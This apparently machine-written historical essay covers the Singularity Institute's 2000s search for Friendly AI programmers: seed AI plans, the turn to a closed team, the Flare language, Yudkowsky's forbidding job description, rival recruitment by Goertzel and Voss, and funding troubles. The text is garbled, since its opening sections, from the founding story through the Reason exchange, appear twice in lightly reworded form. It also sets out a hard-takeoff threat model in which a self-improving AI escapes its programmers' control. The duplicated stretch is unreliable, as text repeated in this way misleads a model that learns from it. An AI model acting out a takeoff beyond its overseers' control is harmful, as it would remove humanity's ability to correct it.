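# The Singularity Institute's search for Friendly AI programmers in the 2000s

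## Why the institute wanted a small team of its own, 2000 to 2003

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit whose founders meant to build the first machine more intelligent than a human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, founded it in Georgia in July 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. The founders planned to build the AI in-house with a very small group of exceptional people, and the institute spent much of the 2000s looking for them but found few. This plan was new in 2000. Only months earlier, Yudkowsky had instead wanted an open project with a whole industry growing around it.

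Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on the Extropy chat list, an online discussion group, according to a copy of the institute's Wikipedia article that a blogger reposted as *Yudkowsky* (2005). That copy dates the institute's founding to 22 July. Issa Rice's later *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 27 July, which is the safer date because the timeline quotes the institute's own account of its incorporation. The institute gave its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Individual donors funded it, and the Atkinses paid for Yudkowsky's research fellowship.

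The "Singularity" in the institute's name meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence through technology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed that programmers write a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use the intelligence it has gained to redesign itself again, until it passes human ability. The programmers would have to write only the first version.

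Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, and that stays this way however far it surpasses human intelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a safeguard would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. Safety therefore depended on getting the AI's own goals right.

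The ideas of seed AI and Friendly AI together led to the argument for being first. Yudkowsky (2001) defined a "hard takeoff" in *Milestones for GISAI*, posted in August 2001 to SL4, a mailing list where he and others discussed the institute's plans. In a hard takeoff, an AI begins to improve itself without significant further help from people and does not stop until it is well past human intelligence. The programmers then lose control, the AI pursues whatever goals it has with far greater ability, and no rival project can catch up in time to correct a mistake. The first team to reach a takeoff therefore decides the outcome for everybody, and it must finish its work on Friendliness before the takeoff starts. Yudkowsky thought he knew how to build things that would be sufficient for a takeoff, but he did not know which of them were necessary, so he could not promise that a half-built AI would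 not take off. A careful team had to allow for a takeoff even in the earliest stage of the work.

The argument depends on how fast the takeoff would be. If a self-improving program keeps needing more hardware or more human ideas, other projects have time to catch up, and the first to finish has only a lead. In that message, Yudkowsky argued that AIs have many advantages that humans lack, which is a reason to take a fast takeoff seriously but doesn't show how fast it would be.

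Another way to act on the same worry was to give the Friendliness design to somebody else's AI project. Yudkowsky tried this once. He recounted in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal* (April 2001) that Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, had asked him for a paper on how to make Webmind's system Friendly. Yudkowsky dropped everything and wrote it in about a week. Webmind then collapsed, which ended the test case.

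### From an AI industry to a private team

When Yudkowsky published his plan at the start of 2000, he thought a real mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so he wanted to spread the work. The institute would lead an open-source project (one whose code anyone may read, use and improve) to build a basic AI architecture called Aicore. Companies would adopt it because it made ordinary software cheaper to write and debug, and their programmers would contribute improvements to the project. His model was the World Wide Web, where small groups had made the core protocols and everyone else had supplied the content.

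Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for building the seed AI before nanotechnology arrived. He admitted that his cost estimates were guesses. He thought $100,000 to $1 million would pay for at least two full-time developers, including himself, and about $10 million would pay for development teams. $100 million or more should be enough to complete the project. He rejected venture capital partly because investors would want to own the code. The project would then have ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers, which he called "probably a net loss".

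Even under this open plan, Yudkowsky doubted that any team could turn his idea for the first version of Aicore into a working design without help from someone of very unusual talent. He also wanted the engineers to make the final choices about the AI's goals, rather than a board of nervous funders, a government or a vote, because he thought whoever understood the seed AI best should decide. Much therefore depended on who the engineers were, even before he decided to have only a few of them.

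Yudkowsky changed the plan within the year. In a note added after the institute's founding, he wrote that much of the document was obsolete. The AI industry might be unnecessary, the institute did not intend to work by open source, and three stages of a seed AI "designed by a private research team" had replaced the long technological timeline. He made the change because he now believed that he understood seed AI better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought. If that proved wrong, the institute could fall back on the old plan. He did not mention danger, or any need to keep the code out of other people's hands.

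A year later, in the August 2001 message to SL4, Yudkowsky described three stages, presumably the same ones. First, the programmers work toward general intelligence, while the program modifies itself only in unintelligent ways. Then the AI uses its general intelligence to understand and rewrite its own design, down to the machine code. Finally, people teach it more than they program it, and its skills reach and then pass the human level. The early milestones are small. The team hand-codes a concept such as "three billiard balls", gets the AI to use it, then deletes it and tries to get the AI to form the concept again unaided. Before any of that, the parts must produce a single thought together, which they can do only because, in his words, "everyone got together and figured out exactly how it was going to work".

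His reasons against open source drew on that picture of a group in one room, working out one thought. On 12 July 2001 a mailing list member who signed as Reason asked why the institute did not put a project on SourceForge, a website that hosts open-source software, and let ten or twenty people work on it part-time. In *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, Yudkowsky (2001) answered that he had once planned to do that, but had changed his mind after reading Eric S. Raymond, the programmer whose essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* he had cited in 2000 in favour of the open plan. He argued that open source works best on things that people already understand, and gave the example of Linux, which was not the first version of Unix. He added that an open-source project is very hard to start without running code that does something impressive, and an AI might need a great deal of code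 before it could even say hello. He also thought that open source suits loosely coordinated work, whereas an AI would probably need a tightly knit team, especially at the beginning.

Reason disagreed, arguing that a mostly complete high-level design was enough because the project could then be divided repeatedly until the pieces were small enough to code. In a second message that day, Yudkowsky conceded that a part-time volunteer could write a piece with a clear boundary, though still as a member of a closed project. He said the rest would take "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team", and he expected the problem to grow as they worked on it.

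The two men disagreed about whether anyone can divide the design of a mind into pieces before somebody has built one. I think Yudkowsky was right to be cautious, since Reason's method starts from a nearly complete design and nobody had one. But this is an argument for a small group at the start. It does not show that a small group could finish, and in early 2000 Yudkowsky himself had estimated that no single project could. The point about running code also counted against the closed plan, because a project with nothing to show has trouble attracting volunteers, donors and recruits.

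## Why the institute wanted a small team of its own, 2000 to 2003

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit whose founders meant to build the first machine more intelligent than a human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, founded it in Georgia in July 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Its founders planned to build the AI in-house with a very small group of exceptional people, and the institute spent much of the 2000s looking for them but found few. This plan was new in 2000. Only months earlier, Yudkowsky had wanted an open project with a whole industry growing around it.

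Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on the Extropy chat list, an online discussion group, according to a copy of the institute's Wikipedia article that a blogger reposted as *Yudkowsky* (2005). The article dates the institute's founding to 22 July. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 27 July and quotes the institute's own account of its incorporation, so 27 July is the more reliable date. The institute's tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Individual donors funded the institute, and the Atkinses paid for Yudkowsky's research fellowship.

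The "Singularity" in the institute's name meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed that programmers write only the first version of a seed AI, a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. It would use the intelligence gained from each redesign to make the next, until it surpassed human ability.

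Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that benefits people, does not harm them, and stays that way however far it surpasses human intelligence. The last condition is the hardest to meet. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a safeguard would eventually fail. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. Safety therefore had to come from the AI's own goals.

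The argument for being first combined the ideas of seed AI and Friendly AI. In August 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a "hard takeoff" in *Milestones for GISAI*, posted to SL4, the mailing list where he and others discussed the institute's plans. In a hard takeoff, an AI begins to improve itself without significant further help from people and does not stop until it is well past human intelligence. The programmers would then have little influence over a far more capable mind pursuing whatever goals it had, and no rival project could catch up in time to correct a mistake. The first team to reach a takeoff would therefore determine the outcome for everybody, and it should finish its work on Friendliness before the takeoff started. Yudkowsky thought he knew how to build things that would be sufficient for a takeoff, but he did not know which of them were necessary, so he could not rule out a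 takeoff by a half-built AI. A careful team had to allow for one even in the earliest stage of the work.

This argument depends on a fast takeoff. If a self-improving program keeps needing more hardware or more human ideas, other projects have time to catch up, and the first to finish has only a lead. Yudkowsky argued in that message that AIs have many advantages that humans lack, which is a reason to take a fast takeoff seriously but doesn't establish how fast a program would improve.

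Another way to act on the same worry was to give the Friendliness design to somebody else's AI project, and Yudkowsky tried this. In April 2001, he recounted in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal* (Yudkowsky 2001) that Ben Goertzel, the chief technology officer of an AI company named Webmind, had asked him for a paper on how to make Webmind's system Friendly. Yudkowsky dropped everything and wrote it in about a week. Webmind then collapsed, which ended the test case.

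### From an AI industry to a private team

When Yudkowsky published his plan at the start of 2000, he thought a real mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so he wanted to spread the work. The institute would lead an open-source effort (anyone could read, use and improve the code) to build a basic AI architecture under the name Aicore. Companies would adopt it because it made ordinary software cheaper to write and debug, and their programmers' improvements would go back into the project. His model was the World Wide Web, where small groups had made the core technologies and everyone else had supplied the content.

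He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was more likely than any other technology to wipe out the human race. To build the seed AI before nanotechnology arrived, he set a target of 2010, with 2005 preferable. He admitted that his budget figures were guesses. Between $100,000 and $1 million would pay for at least two full-time developers, including himself. About $10 million would pay for development teams, and $100 million or more should be enough to finish the project. He rejected venture capital partly because investors would want to own the architecture. The project would then have ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers, which he called "probably a net loss".

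Even under this open plan, before Yudkowsky decided to have only a few engineers, a great deal depended on who they were. He doubted that any team could turn his idea for the first version of Aicore into a working design without help from someone of very unusual talent. He also wanted the engineers to make the final choices about the AI's goals, rather than a board of nervous funders, a government or a vote, because he thought whoever understood the seed AI best should decide.

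Yudkowsky changed the plan within the year. In a note added after the institute's founding, he declared much of the document obsolete. He wrote that the AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not intend to work by open source, and that three stages of a seed AI "designed by a private research team" had replaced the long technological timeline. He explained that he now believed he understood seed AI better, and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought. The old plan would be the fallback if he was wrong. He did not mention danger or any need to keep the code out of other people's hands.

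In the August 2001 message to SL4, Yudkowsky described three stages, presumably the same ones. First, the programmers work toward general intelligence, while the program modifies itself only in unintelligent ways. Then the AI uses its general intelligence to understand and rewrite its own design, down to the machine code. Last, people teach it more than they program it, and its skills rise to the human level and past it. The early milestones are small. The team hand-codes a concept such as "three billiard balls", gets the AI to use it, then deletes it and tries to get the AI to form it again. Before that, the AI's parts must produce a single thought together, which they can do only because, as Yudkowsky put it, "everyone got together and figured out exactly how it was going to work".

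On 12 July 2001 a mailing-list member who signed as Reason asked why the institute did not put a project on SourceForge, a website that hosts open-source software, and let ten or twenty part-time people work on it. In *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that he used to plan that way but had changed his mind after reading the programmer Eric S. Raymond, whose essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* he had cited in 2000 in favour of the open plan. He argued that open source works best on things people already understand, and gave the example of Linux, which was not the first version of Unix. He also said that an open-source project is very hard to start without running code that does something impressive, and that an AI might need a great deal of code before it could even say hello. Finally, he said that open source suits people who work in loose coordination,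 whereas an AI would probably need a tightly knit team, especially at the beginning.

Reason disagreed, arguing that a mostly complete high-level design was enough because the project could then be divided repeatedly until the pieces were small enough to code. In a second message under the same heading, Yudkowsky (2001) partly agreed, saying that a part-time volunteer could write a piece with a clear boundary, though still as a member of a closed project. He thought the rest would take "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team", and he expected the problem to grow as they worked on it.

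They disagreed about whether anyone can divide the design of a mind into parts before somebody has built one. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument for the early stages, since Reason's method starts from a nearly complete design and nobody had one. That supports starting with a small group, but it does not show that a small group could finish, and at the beginning of 2000 he had estimated that no single project could. The point about running code also counted against the closed plan, because a project with nothing to show has trouble attracting volunteers, and probably donors and recruits as well.

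### Flare, the part that outsiders could write

Yudkowsky made an exception for tools, and the institute had one in mind, a new programming language called Flare. In 2000 he had called it the easiest project on his timeline and one he could reasonably hand to someone else. But when Adrian Tymes, a mailing-list member, offered to help write an early piece of the plan, Yudkowsky asked him to hold off. In April 2001 Yudkowsky explained that work on Flare could not start without at least one full-time person to run it. The institute had "a total of one full-time guy", and he was busy with Friendly AI.

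The project started that July with a call to programmers, *PROJ: Flare* (2001), which invited them to look at rough preliminary material and decide how interested they were. About a week later, Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *Fwd: flare announcement* that the board had chosen Dmitriy Myshkin to lead the work. The Flare Project website listed a team of five: Myshkin, Yudkowsky (for the specifications), a senior architect and two software engineers.

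Flare was a proposed programming language that would store both programs and their data in XML, a format of nested, labelled elements to which programmers can add notes without disturbing what is already there. A program could then look through code, including its own, read notes on what each piece was for, change a piece and test the result. According to the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001), such a language would let AI researchers begin work without first becoming specialists in compilers. The document estimates that nine-tenths of self-improving AI, or perhaps 97 per cent, is really cognitive science. Samantha Atkins objected on the mailing list that she could scarcely think of a more crippled way to write something so sophisticated than on top of a format for moving data around. Yudkowsky began his reply, *Re: PROJ: Flare* (2001), by pointing out that programmers had only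 two existing options, plain text and the much older language LISP.

According to the Wikipedia text reposted as *Yudkowsky*, the institute dropped Flare in less than a year because its analysts had decided that inventing a language to tackle AI "just reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". They would probably write the AI in C++ or Java. This account is second-hand and dates from 2005. Rice puts the official cancellation in 2003. Both dates could be right if the work stopped in 2002 and the formal announcement came later. The reason fits the institute's 2001 view that nine-tenths of the problem was cognitive science, which would make a new language an odd place to begin.

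Flare's end mattered for recruitment because Flare was the programming project the institute had opened to outsiders. By the end of 2002, the institute had given up on the thousand volunteers of the old plan and had not recruited the ten developers.

### Two design documents and one salary

A future team would have to work mostly from Yudkowsky's writing. *Creating Friendly AI*, which he released in June 2001, set out a theory of how the AI's goals would differ from human motives and how to build them so that the AI could correct its programmers' mistakes. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided the mind to be built into five levels (code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation) and claimed that intelligence has no single key and comes from many interdependent subsystems. If that claim is right, it strengthens his answer to Reason, since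 a person who writes one subsystem has to understand the others. The seed AI programmer page, the institute's job description for the people who would turn this into code, came later.

The institute appointed a volunteer coordinator, Christian Rovner, in September 2002, and in October it relaunched its website and opened a mailing list for volunteers. The Wikipedia text of 2005 describes 2002 as the institute's best year yet, with funding doubling every year. In early November 2002, Brian Atkins announced that he and Sabine could no longer support the institute financially because of their own money troubles, but would stay on the board.

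Both accounts can be true, because the fellowship was funded separately. Atkins wrote that the donations in the institute's main fund were untouched. But Yudkowsky was a director as well as the research fellow, and the institute had a voluntary rule that it could pay him only with money a donor had specifically released for the fellowship. On 7 November, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that he would need about $32,000 a year to replace the fellowship's $24,000 a year and the rent-free housing the Atkinses had provided on property they owned. An earlier donor had given enough for four months, starting that November.

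He had little hope of getting money from the big foundations. He thought their interests were too narrow, their funding cycles too slow, and their committee members too afraid of looking foolish to each other. He asked instead for names of small foundations where one or two founders could decide quickly, and above all for individuals. Under the 2000 plan, the institute needed at least two full-time developers to do any development. Now he was asking for enough money to support one researcher. If no money came, he would live on his savings until they ran low, then look for a job that left him some energy for the work. He wrote that he would count this as a failure because the work "cannot realistically be done on a part-time basis".

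## What the job description of 2003 and 2004 asked for

Around the time that Yudkowsky was asking donors to replace his salary, he posted a description of the colleagues he hoped to have, "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", on the SL4 mailing list's wiki. Readers were still complaining about it years later on LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality that opened in 2009. The blogger Jeff Kaufman quoted several passages in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) because a researcher had just shown him the description as an example of a crank's work.

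Kaufman dated the page to 2003, but Yudkowsky, in a later discussion, spoke of 2002. The 2005 Wikipedia text, reposted as *Yudkowsky*, gives June 2004, when the institute released a document called "Becoming a Seed AI Programmer" and announced its second researcher. The wiki page must be older than that, because Tyler Emerson, the institute's new executive director, linked to it on 18 May 2004 under the words "Team member requirements" in the first issue of the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson 2004). The June document was probably a copy or revision for the institute's own website.

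The page probably isn't much older than 2002, because in it Yudkowsky expected to write the AI in Java, which he is unlikely to have planned while the institute was still developing Flare. Authors also revise wiki pages, so Yudkowsky and Kaufman may both be right, one about the first draft and the other about the version people read. If the page needs a single date, 2003 is reasonable.

### Geniuses and True Hackers

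Yudkowsky divided the future team into a core group that would work on the AI itself and a smaller number of programmers who might work on whatever pieces the team could separate from it.

He set a higher standard for the core group than any employer would recognise. A LessWrong reader recalled that he spent several pages explaining that the very best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. The core group also needed to know cognitive science, the study of how minds work, since the institute thought most of the problem lay there. Emerson's bulletin described the requirements more briefly, as "Singularitarians with software engineering and cognitive science expertise". A Singularitarian is somebody who wants to help bring about the Singularity and make it go well.

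By asking for a "Singularitarian", the job description made a moral commitment a requirement. On the page, Yudkowsky wrote of people with "a sharp sense of Singularity ethics", meaning, roughly, people who see what follows if a single project may settle the future of humanity. One consequence, according to Emerson, was that the institute would not start a project that carried a major existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival or its whole future) until somebody had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity. Even a talented programmer would have been a poor fit if they were impatient to see the AI run.

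Yudkowsky wrote that the other group would work on tasks that had little to do with "deep AI issues" and that "any decent True Hacker" could understand and do. He used "hacker" in its older sense of a skilled and devoted programmer. These people would need programming ability, experience and "sustained reliable output", and some basic cognitive science would help. He called their places "slots for nongeniuses", did not know how many there would be, and told readers to expect very tight competition for them.

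The division follows from his 2001 reply to Reason. The number of ordinary jobs depended on how much of a mind can be divided into parts with clear boundaries. Michael Wilson, the second researcher, thought very little of it could, which would have left the institute with hardly any places for nongeniuses. In September 2005 he discussed AI design on a mailing list called "seedaiwannabees", a name that probably came from the job description, and Justin Corwin (2005) copied part of the exchange to SL4. Wilson wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind, is very hard to understand, even harder to explain and "just doesn't modularise well". He doubted the value of a large team of programmers, and quoted with approval an engineer who had told him that really innovative software nearly always comes from "a single mad genius".

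Yudkowsky's passage about the True Hackers includes the remark "We will probably, but not definitely, end up working in Java." Thousands of companies already used Java, so this was a large step down in ambition. In June 1999 he had been designing his own language for writing AI, which he presented as the next great transition in programming. Two years later the institute was claiming that Flare would solve problems that programmers could not realistically solve in any other language.

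Java was a defensible choice for a team that would include ordinary programmers, because they already knew it, but readers found it jarring. One joked on LessWrong that he would have nightmares about the best programmers on Earth failing to write a Friendly AI because they had used Java. Another made the better objection that a team as good as the one Yudkowsky described would design its own language while waiting for the theory, since master programmers do that for fun. If so, Yudkowsky had little reason to choose a language in advance.

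Yudkowsky also wrote that he was "tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful", but that he would not hold a person's "reckless youth" against them, so a doctorate need not disqualify anyone permanently. He was plainly joking, but he was also making a serious claim that university training in AI left a person worse prepared than no training at all. He presumably thought that the field taught its students the wrong approach to minds. Perhaps it did, but people with AI doctorates were also best placed to check his technical ideas, and some of them had the knowledge of programming and cognitive science that he was asking for.

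### Why he wanted to scare people away

Near the end, Yudkowsky explained that he had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away". He believed it was true, but thought much of it would be obvious to the right reader. The people he would end up hiring did not need the whole page, because for them "a hint was enough to fill in the rest of the pattern".

There is an argument behind this, though it sounds like vanity. Somebody who accepts the institute's case for being first should be able to work out the consequences alone, for example that the project must come before a programmer's wish to publish or get rich. This ability mattered because nobody had built a Friendly AI, so nobody could give new programmers a full list of the dangers. They would have to notice new dangers themselves, and anyone who needed the known ones spelled out would probably miss the unknown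 ones.

The test measures agreement as well as insight. A very able person who doubts that a takeoff would be fast will not fill in the pattern, because they do not accept the hint. Yudkowsky might have answered that he did not want such a person on the core team. But then the institute was choosing people who already shared its least certain assumption, and it lost the colleagues most likely to notice if that assumption was wrong.

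The other part of the argument concerns the harm a bad hire could do. An ordinary company might lose some money and have a few unpleasant months, but on Yudkowsky's assumptions about takeoff the harm had no obvious limit. His later essay *Above-Average AI Scientists* describes the effects of work on artificial general intelligence as lasting until the stars have burned out, and possibly for ever. In the same essay he admitted that he had been seeing other researchers in the field as departures from what he thought they should be, rather than as themselves. An employer who believes the effects could last that long would turn away a hundred good candidates to keep out one reckless one.

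A frightening advertisement is still a bad way to keep out reckless people, because it discourages readers who lack confidence, and confidence is only loosely related to ability and hardly at all to caution. A careful person with a realistic view of his own talents reads that the best programmers alive may not be good enough and does not apply, while a reckless person who is sure of his own genius applies anyway. The institute then has to reject him by some other means, which it could have used on everybody from the start.

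The danger was also some way off. Emerson reported in May 2004 that the AI's design was nearly complete, but that "a great deal of work" remained on the theory of Friendliness and the project would not begin until the theory was ready. Nobody hired that year could have set off a takeoff, and the institute would have had time to discover a hiring mistake and let the person go.

The most convincing reason for the page's forbidding tone is also a mundane one. It was an easy way to reduce the number of amateurs who wrote in with solutions to Friendly AI. A LessWrong reader who disliked the page granted that he rarely met people who thought they could easily solve the problem, whereas Yudkowsky met them constantly. The institute had one full-time researcher when Yudkowsky wrote the page, and each amateur who wrote in took up part of that researcher's day.

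### Two rival advertisements

Other people were recruiting for the same kind of project at the same time, but in different ways. Ben Goertzel, whose company Webmind had collapsed in 2001, was building a successor called Novamente. On 28 February 2002 he posted a call for help to SL4, where many of Yudkowsky's readers would have seen it. Peter Voss, who ran Adaptive AI in Los Angeles, sent a much shorter one that December.

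Goertzel was no less ambitious than Yudkowsky. In *New Novamente team members sought*, Goertzel (2002) wrote that he and his colleagues believed their finished system would be a seed AI capable of starting a hard takeoff. He claimed to have a fairly complete mathematical design in an unpublished 300-page manuscript, and to have implemented about a fifth of the design. He thought he was considerably further along than Yudkowsky or Voss, but he allowed that whether he was going in the right direction was a matter of opinion until the system worked.

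He had also come to believe in small teams, but from experience. Webmind had employed up to 45 scientists, developers and testers over three years, which he later thought was too many. Novamente had eight people, most of them in Brazil. He estimated that another five to ten excellent people could cut the remaining work to one or two years, from three to five. Like the institute, he kept the code private, though he did so because investors were nervous about open source and he had no time to manage an open project. He wrote that enough money would probably change his mind.

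The great difference is in how he described the people he wanted. He listed four kinds:

- C and C++ programmers who knew Linux or were eager to learn it, had a strong grasp of data structures and algorithms, and could write a clear design document (broken English was fine)
- a mathematician at home in combinatory logic, nonlinear dynamics and probability theory, with a feel for what runs efficiently on a computer
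- somebody to implement a programming language called Sasha, which he had designed for describing structures inside the system
- a cognitive scientist with the time to absorb the whole design and criticise it

A reader could tell from that list within a minute whether to apply. No reader could judge themselves that quickly against Yudkowsky's standard for the core team, because they had no way to look up whether they were better than the best programmers on the planet.

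Goertzel also wrote that brilliance and enthusiasm were important but insufficient. He had tried to involve enthusiastic people without the right skills, "with predictable lack of success". Applicants now signed a nondisclosure agreement, read the design documents for a couple of months, then did a small project, and joined the team if it went well. Goertzel hoped that this "initiation process" did not sound arrogant, and explained that it kept the team from spending its time on people who lacked the skill or the hours.

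The institute could not easily have copied Goertzel, who had code for newcomers to work on and a manuscript for them to read. It had published papers and an unfinished theory, and its policy forbade it to start building, so it had few small programming projects for testing candidates. This partly explains why Yudkowsky described a type of person while Goertzel described jobs.

Goertzel's call contains nothing about ethics. He was asking strangers to help him start a hard takeoff, and the only promise he wanted was that they keep the design secret. This was alarming to anyone who accepted the institute's argument, and it is the best defence of Yudkowsky's demand for moral commitment. Yudkowsky later wrote that Goertzel and Voss were working only on general intelligence, not on Friendly AI, and that people who thought the two problems were similar believed what was convenient.

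None of the three could pay properly. Goertzel offered no salary, only shares in a company that was "not currently making any significant profit" and first claim on paid positions if money came in. He asked for ten to fifteen hours a week because he thought five would be useless. In *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss 2002), Voss wanted one or two people to work full-time in Los Angeles, designing, carrying out and analysing training and testing tasks for his system. He would pay them mostly in "equity and satisfaction", with a little cash.

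The institute was a nonprofit and had no shares to give. Emerson wrote that suitable volunteers might be able to start at once, part-time or full-time, but the same bulletin appealed for matching gifts of up to $10,000 to cover a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. It listed $8,600 in gifts for March and April 2004, plus $280 a month in regular donations. A programmer who joined Novamente or Adaptive AI might have hoped to get rich, but the institute could offer only its mission, which is another reason Yudkowsky needed people who believed in it.

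Despite his politeness, Goertzel had not filled his team, and he said he was "not terribly optimistic" about finding anyone. Several people had tried to join over the previous year, and one had partly succeeded. He blamed the difficulty of the ideas, the lack of pay, and the closeness of a group that had worked together for four years and talked in a kind of shorthand. A newcomer to the institute would have faced all three problems too, whatever the tone of its advertisement.

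### How readers took it

Most of the surviving complaints about the job description date from years after it was published. In late 2009, the institute invited LessWrong readers to come and work with it for a while and urged them not to worry about whether they were good enough. One reader replied that people could hardly be blamed for worrying. He said the job description, "or a similar one", had irritated him when he first read it because it "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'".

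In a separate discussion, another reader said he had the strong impression from something Yudkowsky had written that anybody with an IQ below 9000 should do nothing except give the institute money. He couldn't remember where he had read it, but when somebody suggested the seed AI programmer page, he confirmed that was it. He admitted that the 9000 was his own interpretation and that he didn't think the page mentioned IQ. He was still hoping for "some VERY far removed sub-sub-problem" that he might be allowed to work on.

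The reader misremembered the wording, but his memory is good evidence of its effect. Yudkowsky had offered places to people who were not geniuses, to work on the kind of separate problem this reader wanted, but the reader had forgotten this or never taken it in. Another participant tried to reassure him that if he trusted somebody to build a Friendly AI carefully, he should also trust that person to pick out smaller problems and judge when others had solved them.

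Yudkowsky answered in 2009 that he had been describing the final programming team, and that the institute had other roles. This is partly fair, since the page's title is about programmers and the institute always needed writers, organisers and donors. But in 2004 Emerson's bulletin had sent everybody interested in the development team to that page for the requirements, adding that "we need the very best we can find". A good programmer who wanted to help with the AI would have had no reason to think that the warnings were about somebody else.

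The harshest criticism of the seed AI programmer page came from a researcher in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. In 2017 Kaufman was asking people in the field what they thought of efforts to reduce the risks from superintelligence, and many had not heard of any. This researcher had, and had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and of everything the researcher connected with him, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The researcher gave the page as an example and said it was "clearly written by a crank". Kaufman, who was more sympathetic, at first thought it was someone's parody of Yudkowsky.

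That is one person's opinion, reported second-hand, about a text some fourteen years old. The researcher had also disliked *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Kaufman dated to 2007 and offered as an example of Yudkowsky's more recent work, but Yudkowsky had released it in April 2002. Both texts therefore come from the same short period, and an outsider can learn very little from them about what MIRI was doing in 2017. The researcher's reaction does show how the institute looked in its first years to somebody with the training that Yudkowsky had joked about.

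Kaufman wrote to Yudkowsky and asked whether he had thought the page reasonable at the time. He also asked whether Yudkowsky now saw it as a scientist might see an old paper he would no longer put that way, or one he would retract. Yudkowsky skimmed the page and chose the first.

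## The first search for team members, 2004 to 2006

In April 2003, Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, according to Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Emerson, who had helped to organise a futurist conference at Stanford University, became executive director in March 2004. His bulletin that May included a call for programmers as the eighth of its sixteen items.

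Emerson wrote that the institute's main work would be a software project to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, a Friendly seed AI. The design had grown out of the five levels of mind that Yudkowsky published in 2002, and Emerson described it as far more comprehensive than the published version and close to completion. The theory of Friendliness was less advanced, but Emerson reported that Yudkowsky was making strong progress in turning the informal ideas of *Creating Friendly AI* into a formal theory. The team had two confirmed members, Yudkowsky and somebody Emerson did not name. Finding more people for the core team was "a top priority".

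Readers could not check Emerson's account of the state of the design, because the institute did not publish the design. In November 2005, the Wikipedia text reposted as *Yudkowsky* still described the 2002 paper as the most detailed public version of the institute's AI theory.

### What a recruit could do

The institute's rule against starting the AI project early followed from Yudkowsky's argument about takeoff. In stating the rule, Emerson first required a proof that the net result would be good for all of humanity, but in the next sentence he wrote only that the theory had to be "complete enough to allow project initiation".

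An outsider could check a proof, but only the people writing the theory could judge whether it was complete enough, and in 2004 that meant Yudkowsky. Emerson did not explain what a proof about the future of humanity would look like, so the looser condition, a complete enough theory, was probably the one that applied. Either way, the starting date depended on how fast Yudkowsky could finish the theory.

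Emerson wrote that volunteers who were good enough might be able to start immediately, part-time or full-time, but he did not say what they would work on. They could not write the AI, but they could study the design, help with the theory, or write small experimental programs that carried no risk. He was asking for software engineers who knew cognitive science, although the unfinished part was a formal theory.

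There was still a case for recruiting early. Yudkowsky believed that everyone on the team had to understand the whole design, and that takes time. Goertzel's recruits spent a couple of months just reading. People who had helped work out the theory would also be more likely to notice code that violated it. But an engineer who gave up a job to join would have had to wait for permission to begin, with no date set.

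The institute did have practical work for volunteers, most of it in publicity. The first item in the bulletin was 3 Laws Unsafe, a website about why the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories would fail to make an AI moral. Emerson called it urgent because the film *I, Robot* was due to open on 16 July, and in May he asked for designers, writers and people who could raise the site in search results. The site opened two days before the film, and Slashdot, a popular technology news site, linked to it.

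Volunteers met in an online chat room every Sunday evening. Emerson thanked nine of them by name for their work in March and April, especially Christian Rovner, who had made progress every week for eight weeks. Another of the nine, Michael Roy Ames, formed a Canadian branch that year so that Canadian donors could get tax relief. A third, Michael Anissimov, had volunteered for two years before the institute made him its part-time advocacy director in April 2004. He became full-time in August 2005.

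### Money for one researcher

The institute's funding explains much about the search. Emerson planned to find major donors who would together pledge $10,000 to match other people's gifts over ninety days, for a total of $20,000. One donor had pledged $2,000 by the time the bulletin went out. All the money was for Yudkowsky's salary, so that he could keep working on the theory.

The institute had very few large donors. In March and April 2004 it received $8,600 in single gifts, of which one person gave $7,000 and another gave $1,200. Five people gave between $10 and $150 a month, for a total of $280 a month. That is $3,360 a year, about a tenth of the $32,000 that Yudkowsky had said in 2002 he would need.

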